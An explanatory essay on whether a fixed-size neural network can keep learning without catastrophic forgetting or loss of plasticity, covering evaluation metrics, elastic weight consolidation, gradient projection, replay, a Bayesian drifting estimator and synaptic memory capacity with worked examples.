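# Can a neural network of fixed size keep learning without forgetting or hardening?

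## What it would mean for a fixed network to keep learning

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that keep learning for as long as they are in use, from data that arrive in sequence and change over time. Its literature is largely about two failures of neural networks. A network can lose old skills when it learns new ones (catastrophic forgetting), and it can become steadily worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity). Both are hardest to avoid when the network cannot grow, because everything it learns has to share one set of connections.

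### How training normally works

A neural network is a large arithmetic function. Numbers such as the pixel values of an image go in, pass through layers of simple units, and come out as an answer, for instance a probability for each of the ten digits. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the one influences the other, and whatever the network has learned lies in its weights. They start out random. A loss function then scores how wrong the outputs are on some examples, and the gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small way in the opposite direction:

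w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights together, ∇L(w) for the gradient, and η for the step size, also known as the learning rate. Training consists mostly of repeating this update many times. Learning is slow when the step size is tiny, but a large step size makes the weights overshoot, and the loss can go up.

In practice, each step uses the gradient on a small batch of examples to approximate the gradient on the whole data set. The approximation is unbiased only if the batch is a random sample, which is why engineers shuffle the data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trace this habit to an assumption behind most supervised learning, that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. In a shuffled stream, a step that helps with sevens and hurts threes does little harm, because the next batches also contain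 threes and correct the weights. If all the threes come before all the sevens, the later batches contain no threes to make that correction.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured how much the order of training data affects accuracy. They made twenty tasks from images of handwritten digits, each with 1,000 training images rotated by an angle specific to that task. A small network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached an average accuracy of 89% after five passes over the shuffled data from all the tasks. When the same design was trained on the tasks in sequence, with five passes over each, it ended at 43%. With a single pass the figures were 83% and 53%, so the extra passes widened the gap.

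The other habit is to stop training once the loss is low enough. Developers then freeze the weights and deploy the network. Deployed language models have frozen weights, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and what a chatbot seems to remember about a user is stored in notes outside the weights.

### One network, one stream

The question is whether a network with a fixed number of weights can keep learning from a single stream of experience that is not shuffled and does not end. Nobody may reset the network to random weights and retrain it on everything.

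A system can look successful without solving the problem. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, name three ways this can happen: the system stops updating, replays its entire past, or uses a separate model for each task. The first rules out new learning, and the other two need storage, model size or computation that grows without limit. Any assessment therefore has to count whatever the system keeps alongside its network. Meinert and colleagues, who write about reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards), also want the system to learn over an uninterrupted lifetime, without being told where one task ends and the next begins, and without the world being reset after a mistake. Most experiments relax at least some of these conditions, so their results usually describe an easier problem than the one just stated.

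In some settings, a network should learn until it is good enough and then stop. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, observe that if one fixed way of behaving were best forever, learning would end once the agent found it. Their argument for continuing to learn relies on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much richer than any agent's capacity to represent it that it will look unpredictable and changing to the agent. This is hard to doubt for a small network in a rich environment, but it is an assumption that the hypothesis holds for every agent, however large.

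Ideally, a network on such a stream keeps learning and retains what still matters. It may instead forget, or it may ossify, meaning that it can no longer usefully learn, either because something protects its weights from change or because the network itself has degraded. These two causes can look the same from outside. The network may also become incoherent, so that its weights and outputs keep changing but it performs badly on both old and new tasks.

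Drift is the least studied of these. The best reason to take it seriously is that an agent's behaviour determines which data it learns from. If a bad update makes a robot avoid stairs, for example, the robot stops gathering the experience that would have corrected the update. Meinert and colleagues describe this dependence and warn that it can restrict later adaptation. They do not report that it can also lead to incoherence, which is an inference from their point.

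### Stable does not mean still

A network that has "stabilised", in the sense used here, still changes, but in bounded and selective ways. Researchers define stability as the ability to keep earlier learning while learning something new, and plasticity as the ability to learn new things. The tension between them is called the stability-plasticity dilemma. Meinert and colleagues warn that stability "should not be confused with immutability". A network that has learned last year's tax rules ought to overwrite them when the law changes. On their account, damage is the loss of an ability that still applies or that the system may need again.

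Weights can even change a great deal without changing the network's behaviour. A network of two purely linear layers multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. If we multiply the first layer's matrix by any invertible matrix and undo that in the second layer with the inverse, every weight may change without affecting the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), an analysis of deep linear networks, concludes from this kind of freedom that the dilemma need not apply to the whole network, even if it applies to single connections.

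It seems to me too quick to treat this freedom as good news for learning. The weights can change without harm, but gradient descent won't necessarily keep to the harmless changes. And if two tasks require different outputs for the same input, no setting of the weights can produce both. Anand and Precup, whose work Meinert and colleagues discuss, found this conflict even without a neural network. A plain lookup table of value estimates either tracks present conditions and overwrites the old estimates, or keeps the old estimates and is less accurate about the present.

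### Loops on top of loops

A learning loop is a process, such as gradient descent, that repeatedly changes part of a system in response to feedback. Learning often involves a stack of these loops running at different speeds, where the slower ones set how the faster ones learn. For example, a swimmer adjusts her stroke from one length to the next, her coach changes the drills after watching for a month, and the club rewrites its coaching manual every few years based on how its swimmers have done. In a neural network, the fast loop might be gradient descent on the weights, and a slower one might adjust the step size or select which weights can still change.

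Suppose the club's early members are all sprinters. The manual fills up with sprint drills, which work so well that after a while nobody sees a reason to revise it. Then someone joins who wants to swim across a lake. She still improves from week to week, since her own loop and her coach's are both running, but only slowly, because the drills were made for another sport. This problem doesn't show up in the club's sprint results. The club's stack stopped generalising too early, because its slowest loop, which revises the manual, settled after exposure to only a narrow range of tasks. Further practice now makes the club better at sprinting but no better at teaching anything else.

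### Keeping score

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato set out a table that can hold much of the evidence on forgetting and ossification. The entry in row i and column j, R(i, j), is the network's accuracy on unseen examples of task j just after training on task i. The diagonal holds the score on each task just after the network trained on it. Entries below the diagonal are later scores on old tasks, and entries above it are scores on tasks still to come.

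Two hypothetical networks of the same design each learn three ten-way classification tasks in order. An untrained network scores 0.10 on any of the tasks by guessing, and a freshly initialised network trained on one task alone reaches 0.90.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting network, after task 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| after task 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| after task 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
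| Ossifying network, after task 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| after task 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| after task 3 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Both finish with the same average accuracy, 0.55, but they differ on the other measures.

| Measure | How to compute it | Forgetting network | Ossifying network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | mean of the last row | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Backward transfer | mean of R(3, j) − R(j, j) for tasks 1 and 2 | −0.525 | −0.025 |
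| Average forgetting | mean of best earlier score − R(3, j) for tasks 1 and 2 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| Forward transfer | mean of R(j−1, j) − untrained score for tasks 2 and 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Plasticity gap | mean of fresh network's score − R(j, j) for tasks 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.50 |

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, and a large negative value is catastrophic forgetting. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) measures forgetting as the drop from the network's best score on a task, whereas backward transfer starts from the score just after training on that task. The two measures agree in the invented example but can differ. In a case from the paper, a task's accuracy runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 as later tasks arrive. Forgetting is 0.3, but backward transfer is −0.2 and doesn't reflect the temporary improvement from later learning.

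Forward transfer is the head start that earlier tasks give on a new task before any training on it, so it leaves out how quickly the network then learns that task. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician who, after learning hundreds of concepts, picks up the next one faster. Measuring this kind of speed requires testing often during training and plotting a learning curve.

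The reference point for plasticity is a fresh network. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2025) say in *AltNet* that a network has lost plasticity when further training cannot improve its performance as effectively as it would improve that of a newly initialised counterpart. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) averages the diagonal as a measure of new learning, but the diagonal alone is not enough, since a run of harder tasks lowers it even in a network that has lost no plasticity. Chaudhry and colleagues measure intransigence, their term for the inability to learn new tasks, against a model with access to all the data so far. Neither comparison is enough to identify why a gap exists. A fresh network has nothing to remember, so an old one may perform worse because its weights are protected, because it has degraded, or because it has no spare capacity.

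*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) defines plasticity by the share of a network's excess loss that training removes within a fixed budget. The excess is the current loss minus the lowest loss that any setting of the network's weights could reach. Under this definition, a network that is too small for the task isn't counted as having stopped learning. However, the lowest reachable loss is hard to know for a large network, whereas a fresh network is easy to train for comparison.

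It also matters whether accuracy is measured on the training data or on unseen inputs. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that loss of plasticity can mean losing trainability, which is the ability to reduce error on new training data, or keeping trainability but losing generalisation, which is good performance on cases outside the training data.

On the rotated digits, average accuracy after five passes per task was 0.43 and backward transfer was −0.40, so the network must have scored about 0.81 on a typical task just after learning it. With a single pass per task, the corresponding score is about 0.61. The network therefore learned each task better with the extra passes, but then forgot far more of what it had learned as it trained on later tasks.

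Accuracy on old tasks often drops sharply at the start of a new one and then partly recovers. The table misses this effect, called the stability gap, because the network is tested only at the end of each task. The table also doesn't show why a score on an old task is low. The network may have lost the skill, or it may have kept the skill but failed to identify which goal now applies, a distinction that Meinert and colleagues take from work by Kessler and colleagues.

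### Why forecasters argue about it

AI forecasters disagree about how hard continual learning will be. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks its absence from language models is a "huge huge problem". Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, gave 2032 as his even-odds date for AI that learns on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. The publication Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him about the bottleneck. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in August 2025 that the problem might be "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas, who predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In early 2026 Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was a "good chance" of a solution within a year or two. He added that AI might get most of the way without continual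 learning, through broad training before release and long stretches of text to read afterwards. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the weights need to change in use. Patel's test is whether an AI video editor understands his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would. A system with good enough notes might pass that test with every weight frozen.

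## How new learning overwrites old, and how protecting the old hardens the network

When a network that has learned task A trains on task B, it changes the weights that produce its answers on A. Whether this worsens its performance on A depends on the angle between the two tasks' gradients.

### One step for B, measured on A

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the current weights. If the weights change by a small vector d, A's loss changes by approximately

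ΔL_A ≈ g_A · d + ½ dᵀH_A d

The dot product g_A · d multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. H_A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Gradient descent on B sets d = −η g_B, so

ΔL_A ≈ −η g_A · g_B + ½ η² g_Bᵀ H_A g_B

For a small step size, the first term usually dominates. If the dot product is positive, the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, and a step for B also lowers A's loss. If it is negative, the step raises A's loss, an effect called interference.

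This changes once training on A has finished. At a minimum of A's loss, g_A is zero, so the first term vanishes and only the curvature term remains. That term can't be negative at a minimum, so the first step for B increases A's loss if the loss curves in the direction of the step, and leaves it unchanged if the loss is flat in that direction.

A model with two weights is enough for an example. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Task A is a single example, the input (1, 0) with target 1, and training from zero ends at the weights (1, 0). Task B is the input (0.8, 0.6) with target 0. The model's output for B is 0.8 at first. Its gradient is always the error times the input, so training on B can only move the weights along the direction (0.8, 0.6), and it stops when B's error is gone:

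(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

On task A, the model now outputs 0.36 instead of 1, an error of 0.64. This raises A's loss from 0 to ½ × 0.64², or about 0.2. The curvature term gives this increase exactly because the loss is quadratic.

Yet the weights (1, −1.33) solve both tasks, so the model had enough capacity for both. Gradient descent didn't reach them because it stops at the nearest weights that solve B, which are 0.8 away, while the joint solution is 1.33 away. B's loss is already zero at the nearer point, so further training on B doesn't move the weights. The forgetting comes from the order of training. If training alternates between the two tasks, the error on A after each round of training on B is 64% of what it was after the previous round on B, and it falls to about 0.01 after the tenth.

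### How bad it can get

The standard reference for catastrophic forgetting is a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen. Their finding was awkward for anyone who wanted to use neural networks as models of the mind because, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, people learn things in sequence as they grow up and go to school.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out how severe forgetting can be in linear models like the one above, but with any number of weights. They train to convergence on one task at a time, without protecting earlier ones. They also assume that a single setting of the weights, of limited length, solves every task. The model therefore always has room for all the tasks, and the order of training causes all the forgetting.

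With two tasks seen once each, the model is sure to forget nothing, whatever the labels, only if every principal angle between the two sets of inputs is 0 or 90 degrees, meaning that each direction in one set is either shared with the other or perpendicular to it. Forgetting is worst at intermediate angles. This result assumes a limit on the size of the weights that solve both tasks, so nearly identical inputs must have nearly identical targets. The two-weight example violates that assumption if B's input tilts ever closer to A's while its target stays at 0. The error on A then keeps increasing, but the weights that solve both tasks grow without limit.

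A linear model can forget almost everything over a long sequence of tasks seen once each. Evron and colleagues construct a worst case in which neighbouring tasks are very similar and each task moves the weights only slightly towards a solution that fits all the tasks, but the last task is almost perpendicular to most of the earlier ones. Gradual change between tasks can therefore cause as much forgetting as abrupt change.

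Evron and colleagues prove that if the same tasks keep coming back, either in a fixed cycle or at random, forgetting shrinks towards zero even when nothing protects the old learning. The proof covers linear models and tasks that a single set of weights can solve together, and it doesn't help with a skill whose tasks stop appearing.

### What survives inside a deep network

Forgetting is uneven across a network's layers. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers of three designs on five categories of the CIFAR-10 image set and then on the other five. Each task had its own output layer but shared all the layers below it. During the second task, the layers near the input barely changed how they represented images, while the shared layers near the output changed a lot. Resetting those upper layers to their weights from the end of the first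 task restored much of the lost accuracy, and resetting the lower layers helped less.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports that several later studies similarly find interference strongest at the output. A linear readout can often still extract information about old tasks from the inner layers, and in those cases retraining the output layer recovers the skill fairly easily. A low score on an old task can therefore overstate what the network has lost, although the network still gives wrong answers until someone retrains the output layer.

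Ramasesh and colleagues also apply the gradient argument to a network's learned features. If only the last layer changes, a training step on new examples shifts the output for an old example in proportion to how much their features overlap. The old outputs don't change if there is no overlap, and if the overlap is complete and the labels are the same, the new task amounts to more training on the old one. When the researchers blended images from a new task with images from the old one in varying proportions, forgetting was greatest at intermediate proportions, much as it is in the linear theory.

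How similar two tasks are to a network depends on its earlier training. A network that had only learned to tell objects apart, such as ships from trucks, forgot more when the next task was about animals than when it was about other objects. But when a network had first learned two kinds of animal and two kinds of object together, a new object task made it forget more about the objects than about the animals. The proposed explanation is that the mixed training had led the network to represent animals and objects with different features, so learning about one no longer interfered with what it knew about the other.

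Widening these networks, over roughly a tenfold range in the number of weights, made little difference to how much they forgot. This fits the idea that the order of training matters more than the network's capacity, at least for two tasks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites later work that finds less forgetting in wider networks, so the effect of size probably depends on the tasks and the training.

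### Springs on the important weights

If B's training damages A by moving weights in directions where A's loss curves, an obvious remedy is to penalise those movements. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this one weight at a time. After training on A, it saves the weights w* and an importance score F_i for each of them. Training on B then minimises

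L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value. F_i sets the stiffness of weight i's spring, and λ scales the stiffness of every spring.

The score comes from the Fisher information. It is the squared derivative, with respect to weight i, of the log probability that the network gives to an answer, averaged over examples from task A. A high score means a small change in the weight shifts the network's predictions a lot. Ramasesh and colleagues found that 200 images gave a reasonably stable estimate for their classifiers.

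*Natural continual learning* (Kao, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) explains the Bayesian justification, in which the learner's beliefs about the weights after task A serve as its prior beliefs for task B. EWC approximates those beliefs with a bell curve centred on w*, and the Fisher information sets the curve's precision (the inverse of its variance). The full Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so a million weights would require a trillion numbers. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one number per weight.

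In the two-weight example, if the targets have noise of variance 1, the Fisher scores after task A are 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, because A's input doesn't involve the second weight. The penalty holds the first weight at 1 and leaves the second free to change, so training on B ends at (1, −1.33), which solves both tasks.

*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the objective as the new task's loss plus one quadratic penalty for each earlier task. These penalties can be merged into one, which keeps storage at two numbers per weight. But a Fisher score is never negative, so the total stiffness on a weight never falls as tasks accumulate.

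*NORACL* (Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of EWC's penalty in a simple case adapted from Kirkpatrick and colleagues. Each task is to attach a random label to a random pattern, using M hidden units whose incoming weights stay fixed. When pattern t arrives, EWC corrects only a fraction 1/(1 + t/M) of the error on it. With 100 hidden units, the network corrects half of the error on the hundredth pattern and a tenth of the error on the nine-hundredth. By then the penalty has grown so large that a new task can hardly change the weights, even though nothing in the network has broken.

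For networks in general, Raghunathan and colleagues approximate a weight's remaining plasticity by its effective learning rate, η/(1 + λF_i), and count the weight as locked when this rate falls below a tenth of η. They trained networks with EWC on ten versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels scrambled differently. With one hidden layer, a network with about 13,000 weights reached a final average accuracy of 44%, and one with about 51,000 reached 76%. On a sequence of five tasks that each involved telling two digits apart, the same networks all scored between 70% and 73%. Hardening therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common. When new tasks can reuse features that the old ones already protect, EWC's penalty holds the weights close to where the new tasks need them.

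### When the springs are too weak

EWC can also fail in the opposite way. The Fisher information has two versions. The model version averages over answers drawn from the network's own predictions, while the empirical version uses the recorded labels. Common implementations compute the empirical version, according to *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026). The empirical score scales with the square of the remaining error, so if the network gives the right answer a probability of 99%, that example contributes about a hundredth as much protection as one at 90%.

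The two-weight model is an extreme case because it fits task A perfectly after training. The gradient of A's loss is then zero, and so are the empirical scores. EWC therefore offers no protection, and training on B leads to the same (0.36, −0.48) as before. The penalty can also be negligible in practice. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), a study of battery ageing, it was about a ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss when the researchers computed the scores after training had converged. They instead computed the scores early, at the tenth pass over the data, so that the penalty would have an effect.

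*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) identifies the same weakness in classifiers. Wiest's correction divides out the size of the output error, so that well-learned examples count as much as badly learned ones. It raised accuracy on the ImageNet-R image benchmark by 2.00 percentage points over ordinary EWC, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 3.07. The correction also stops corrupted examples with high loss from dominating the scores. Without it, EWC may give the strongest protection to what the network learned from bad data. At a perfect fit, though, the corrected score is undefined, and Wiest's implementation sets it to zero.

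These gains are real but modest, and there is still some doubt about how well Fisher scores identify the weights that matter. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that scaling each weight's penalty by its Fisher score worked significantly better than penalizing all weights equally. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, cite other experiments in which equal penalties did about as well. Kao and colleagues add that practitioners often have to change the strength of the penalty by several orders of magnitude from the value derived from the Bayesian argument. The approximation is therefore a poor guide to how much a network can safely keep learning.

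Even an exact penalty wouldn't control the path that training takes. Kao and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which gradient descent on the correct Bayesian objective temporarily forgets the old task before reaching a solution that fits both tasks. In another example, it gets stuck in a poor local minimum and permanently forgets the old task.

### Removing the harmful part of the gradient

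For a single example, the update to a layer's weights combines the layer's input with an error signal, as in the two-weight model, where the gradient was the error times the input. Gradient projection removes the part of each update that lies along the old inputs, so the layer's response to those inputs cannot change.

The method first records the inputs to each layer on task A and stores a set of directions that spans them. During task B, it subtracts from every gradient the component along the stored directions. In the example, the stored direction is (1, 0), so the subtraction turns B's direction (0.8, 0.6) into (0, 0.6). Only the second weight moves, and it stops at −1.33. This solves both tasks without any penalty strength to tune.

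After B the store holds (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which span the plane, so the projected gradient is zero for any third task. A layer with 1,000 inputs has at most 1,000 independent directions, so the store never needs to hold more than that. Once the stored inputs span all of them, the layer can't learn anything more. Until then, it learns at full speed in the free directions, so a network may show little sign of hardening until few free directions are left.

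Two independent demands on two weights leave no room for further learning. In a deep network, projection can run out of directions while there is still room, because it reserves directions that old inputs occupied, even if later layers ignore what happens there and a change would do no harm. A practical method therefore has to decide which directions are important enough to reserve. Kao and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose them, or how these methods behave once the tasks begin to fill the network.

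A softer version shrinks the harmful part of the gradient instead of removing it. But Kao and colleagues point out that training still moves toward a minimum of the new task's loss alone. Given long enough, it can reach one that destroys the old skill, unless the step size in the harmful directions is exactly zero. Soft projection therefore mostly delays the forgetting that hard projection prevents, though hard projection risks blocking new answers.

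Their own method combines a soft projection with an EWC-style pull towards the old weights. It did better than the alternatives they tested on two image benchmarks, both when the network was told which task it faced and when all tasks shared one output layer without that information. But it relies on a precision matrix that grows with every task, so it postpones hardening rather than preventing it.

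### Practising the old with the new

In the usual form of replay, which Zhu and Jin (2026) describe in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, a buffer holds a small set of data from old tasks, and each training batch mixes some of it with new data. The update then follows g_A + g_B, so A's gradient counteracts B's as soon as training on B begins to raise the error on A. In the two-weight model, this leads to (1, −1.33), because that is the only point where both errors are zero.

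Old examples can also serve as constraints. Gradient episodic memory, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed in the paper behind the accuracy table, changes any training step that would raise the loss on those examples. Learning without forgetting, which Zhu and Jin also test, needs no old data. It keeps a frozen copy of the old network and trains the new network to reproduce the copy's outputs on the new task's inputs while learning the new labels. This preserves the old behaviour only on the kinds of input that the new task contains.

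EWC and replay are quite different methods, but Ramasesh and colleagues found that both reduce forgetting mainly by keeping the layers near the output from changing. Replay is more flexible because it constrains the network's behavior on the stored examples, so any individual weight can still change.

Keeping every example takes storage that grows without limit as tasks are added. A buffer of 1,000 examples can hold 100 from each of ten tasks but only one from each of a thousand. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports that researchers looked for alternatives such as weight protection partly because storing real experiences seemed impractical as tasks became more numerous and complex.

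Replay also slows new learning, even with unlimited storage. If training gives every task equal weight, the newest of t tasks gets only 1/t of each update, which is a thousandth when there are a thousand tasks. An engineer can instead reserve half of every batch for new data, but the old tasks then share the other half, and each gets less practice as their number grows. Replay alone also does not detect when old examples are out of date. If tax law changes, a buffer of last year's questions and answers will pull the network away from the new law.

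### Hardening in one dimension

Hardening can be the right thing to do, and an estimator with one unknown number shows exactly when. Suppose the learner wants to know a quantity μ and receives noisy measurements x₁, x₂ and so on, each with noise of variance 1. It knows nothing about μ at the start. If it assumes that μ never changes, Bayes' rule gives

mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + (1/n)(xₙ − mₙ₋₁)

where mₙ is the estimate after n measurements. Every measurement adds 1 to the precision, so after n of them the precision is n, and the newest one gets a weight of 1/n. After 1,000 measurements, that weight is 0.001.

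This is EWC with a single weight. Each measurement is a task with a Fisher score of 1, and the old estimate is the anchor. With λ = 1, training on the nth task minimises ½(xₙ − m)² + ½(n − 1)(m − mₙ₋₁)², and the solution is the update above. Replaying every measurement with equal weight gives the same answer, since the estimate is the average of all the measurements so far.

Now suppose that μ drifts, and takes a random step with variance q = 0.01 before each measurement. Let P be the learner's uncertainty (its variance) just before a measurement. The measurement gets the weight K = P/(P + 1), after which the uncertainty falls to P/(P + 1). The drift then adds q. The uncertainty stops changing when

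P = P/(P + 1) + q, or P² − qP − q = 0

For q = 0.01 the positive solution is P ≈ 0.105, which gives K ≈ 0.095.

| Measurement | Weight if μ is constant | Weight if μ drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 0.100 | 0.126 |
| 100th | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 1,000th | 0.001 | 0.095 |

Both estimators follow Bayes' rule and differ only in their assumptions about the world. In a drifting world, old measurements lose relevance as fast as new ones arrive, so the learner's uncertainty never falls to zero and it keeps learning.

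Suppose μ has been 0 for 1,000 measurements and then jumps to 1. After 100 more measurements, the constant-world estimate is on average 0.09, and it takes another 900 to reach 0.5. The drifting-world estimate reaches 0.5 about seven measurements after the jump.

This responsiveness makes the estimator that assumes drift less accurate if μ is constant. It keeps adjusting to noise, so the variance of its error stays near 0.05, while the other estimator's falls to 0.001 after 1,000 measurements. The estimator that assumes drift also forgets by design, so a measurement from 50 steps ago has less than 1% of the influence of the newest one.

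Levinstein and colleagues prove a related result for linear models with many weights. They consider a fixed collection of tasks that one setting of the weights can solve, presented in random order, and penalise changes in all weights equally. No method can guarantee that the average loss falls faster than 1/k after k tasks. A constant penalty comes close to that rate. A suitably increasing penalty achieves it, as does training for fewer and fewer steps on each successive task. A network should therefore harden if its collection of tasks never changes.

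The schedule also depends on knowing when learning will end, so it doesn't apply to an endless stream of tasks. For a sequence of 1,000 tasks, the penalty doubles by the halfway point and is about 500 times its initial value at the last task. The paper leaves open whether the penalty is necessary for the best rate or only for the proof. Its setting also has no noise and no conflict between tasks. The theorem therefore supports hardening a network only if its world stays constant.

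### Penalties that fade

The estimator suggests letting old importance scores decay in EWC. Online EWC, which Schwarz and colleagues introduced in 2018 as part of Progress and Compress, keeps one running record of importance instead of a separate penalty for each task. If the record shrinks by a factor γ before each new score is added, stiffness no longer grows without limit. In the one-weight case, the total settles at 1/(1 − γ), and the newest measurement has a weight of 1 − γ. Setting γ to 0.905 reproduces the drifting-world estimator.

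Raghunathan and colleagues use a version that averages instead of adding, so the record moves part of the way from its old value to the score on the latest task. The resulting stiffness can't exceed what the largest single-task score would give. Their formula for random patterns assumes that scores add up without limit, so it doesn't strictly describe the networks they trained. But when they trained fixed-size networks on 50 scrambled-digit tasks in sequence, the effective number of plastic weights still kept falling. A ceiling on the penalty guarantees some plasticity, but perhaps very little. The network that did best in this test added units as it went, which a fixed-size network can't do, and it still finished with an average accuracy of only about 48%.

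Fading penalties can also work without anyone marking where one task ends and the next begins. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) recomputes the importance scores for its EWC comparison agents every 10,000 steps, whatever the agent is doing. The researchers still had to choose the penalty strength by trying five values and keeping the best, which isn't possible for a system that gets only one run.

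Choosing how fast the penalty should fade is hard. In the estimator, when drift is slow and the noise has variance 1, the right weight for new evidence is roughly the square root of the drift variance. If the drift variance falls by a factor of 100, the right weight falls from 0.095 to about 0.01. Choosing the fade rate for a network would therefore require knowing how fast its knowledge goes out of date, and this differs from one subject to another. Tax rules may change every year, for example, while arithmetic stays the same. With a single γ for all weights, either arithmetic fades along with the tax rules, or last year's tax rules are kept as firmly as arithmetic. A skill that is still correct but rarely needed also loses its protection, since less than 1% of the original protection is left after 50 tasks at γ = 0.905.

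The estimator also shows a limit of intransigence, which Chaudhry and colleagues measure against a model trained on all the data so far. In one dimension, that model is the average of all the data, which is also what the constant-world estimator computes. Its intransigence is therefore zero after the jump from 0 to 1, even though it has barely moved. Comparing it with a fresh estimator that sees only the new measurements would reveal the problem immediately. The measure works well when tasks have different inputs and a single model can satisfy all of them. It can miss hardening when the right answer itself has changed, because the reference model is also built on the assumption of a constant answer, which caused the hardening.

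Hardening caused by protection is easy to test for, because the obstacle usually lies outside the network's weights. An engineer can copy the network, switch off the penalty, projection or replay in the copy, and train it on the new task alone. If the copy learns as well as a freshly initialised network, the protection was causing the problem, and loosening it will restore learning but cause some forgetting. If the copy still learns poorly, the cause lies in the network itself.

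## How much a network of fixed size can keep

The two-weight model forgot task A even though one setting of its weights solved both tasks, so better training could have prevented the loss. But a network of fixed size that keeps learning unrelated things will eventually run out of room, and then it will have to forget something, however well it is trained. Neuroscientists have worked out how soon this happens in a very simple kind of memory.

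### A million switches

In the brain, a synapse connects two neurons, and its strength acts as a weight. In the early 1990s, a project led by D. Amit tried to build an associative memory on an electronic chip. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, recalls that new memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store practically nothing. Theories from the 1980s had predicted a far larger capacity, but they assumed that a synapse could grow stronger without limit.

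Amit and Fusi then analysed synapses with limits. In the simplest case, each synapse is a switch that is either strong or weak. A memory is a random pattern that assigns one of these positions to each of N synapses. When the memory arrives, each synapse takes up its assigned position with probability q and otherwise ignores the memory, so q acts as a learning rate. Each later memory leaves a given synapse alone with probability 1 − q. After t later memories, the fraction of synapses that still carry the first one is

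q(1 − q)ᵗ ≈ q e^(−qt)

To detect an old memory, an observer compares the synapses with the original pattern. Some will match by chance, and with N synapses this chance agreement fluctuates by about 1/√N. Dividing the signal by the noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR(t) ≈ q√N e^(−qt)

Benna and Fusi (*Computational principles of biological memory*, 2015) count a memory as lost once this ratio falls below 1, which happens after the network stores ln(q√N)/q more memories. For a million synapses, √N is 1,000.

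| q | SNR when new | Lifetime in memories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 7 |
| 0.1 | 100 | about 46 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 230 |
| 0.0027 | 2.7 | about 370 |

The first row is an overestimate, because the exponential formula is only accurate for small q. At q = 1, each new memory resets every switch, so only the newest one remains.

The last row shows the longest memory lifetime this design can reach, √N/e, at a learning rate of q = e/√N. A million synapses can therefore hold about 370 memories, but each starts with a signal-to-noise ratio of only 2.7, too weak a signal for the memory to generalise well. Fusi notes that when a memory is just above the threshold, the network may respond correctly to the exact input it was trained on but fail on a degraded version.

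Memory lifetime grows much more slowly than the number of synapses. With 100 million synapses instead of one million, the lifetime at q = 0.01 only doubles, to about 460. Lowering the learning rate to the optimum for the larger network raises the lifetime to about 3,700, ten times the best lifetime with one million synapses.

If synapses had no limits, the signal from a memory would never fade, but the noise would grow with each new memory. The signal-to-noise ratio would be roughly √(N/t), where N is the number of synapses and t is the number of memories stored, so a million synapses could hold on the order of a million memories. Because all the memories would be equally strong, they would all become unreadable at about the same time. Limited synapses avoid this collapse by losing old memories to make room for new ones. *The Impact of Sparse Coding on Memory Lifetimes* calls such a memory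 system a palimpsest, after the parchments that scribes scraped clean and reused.

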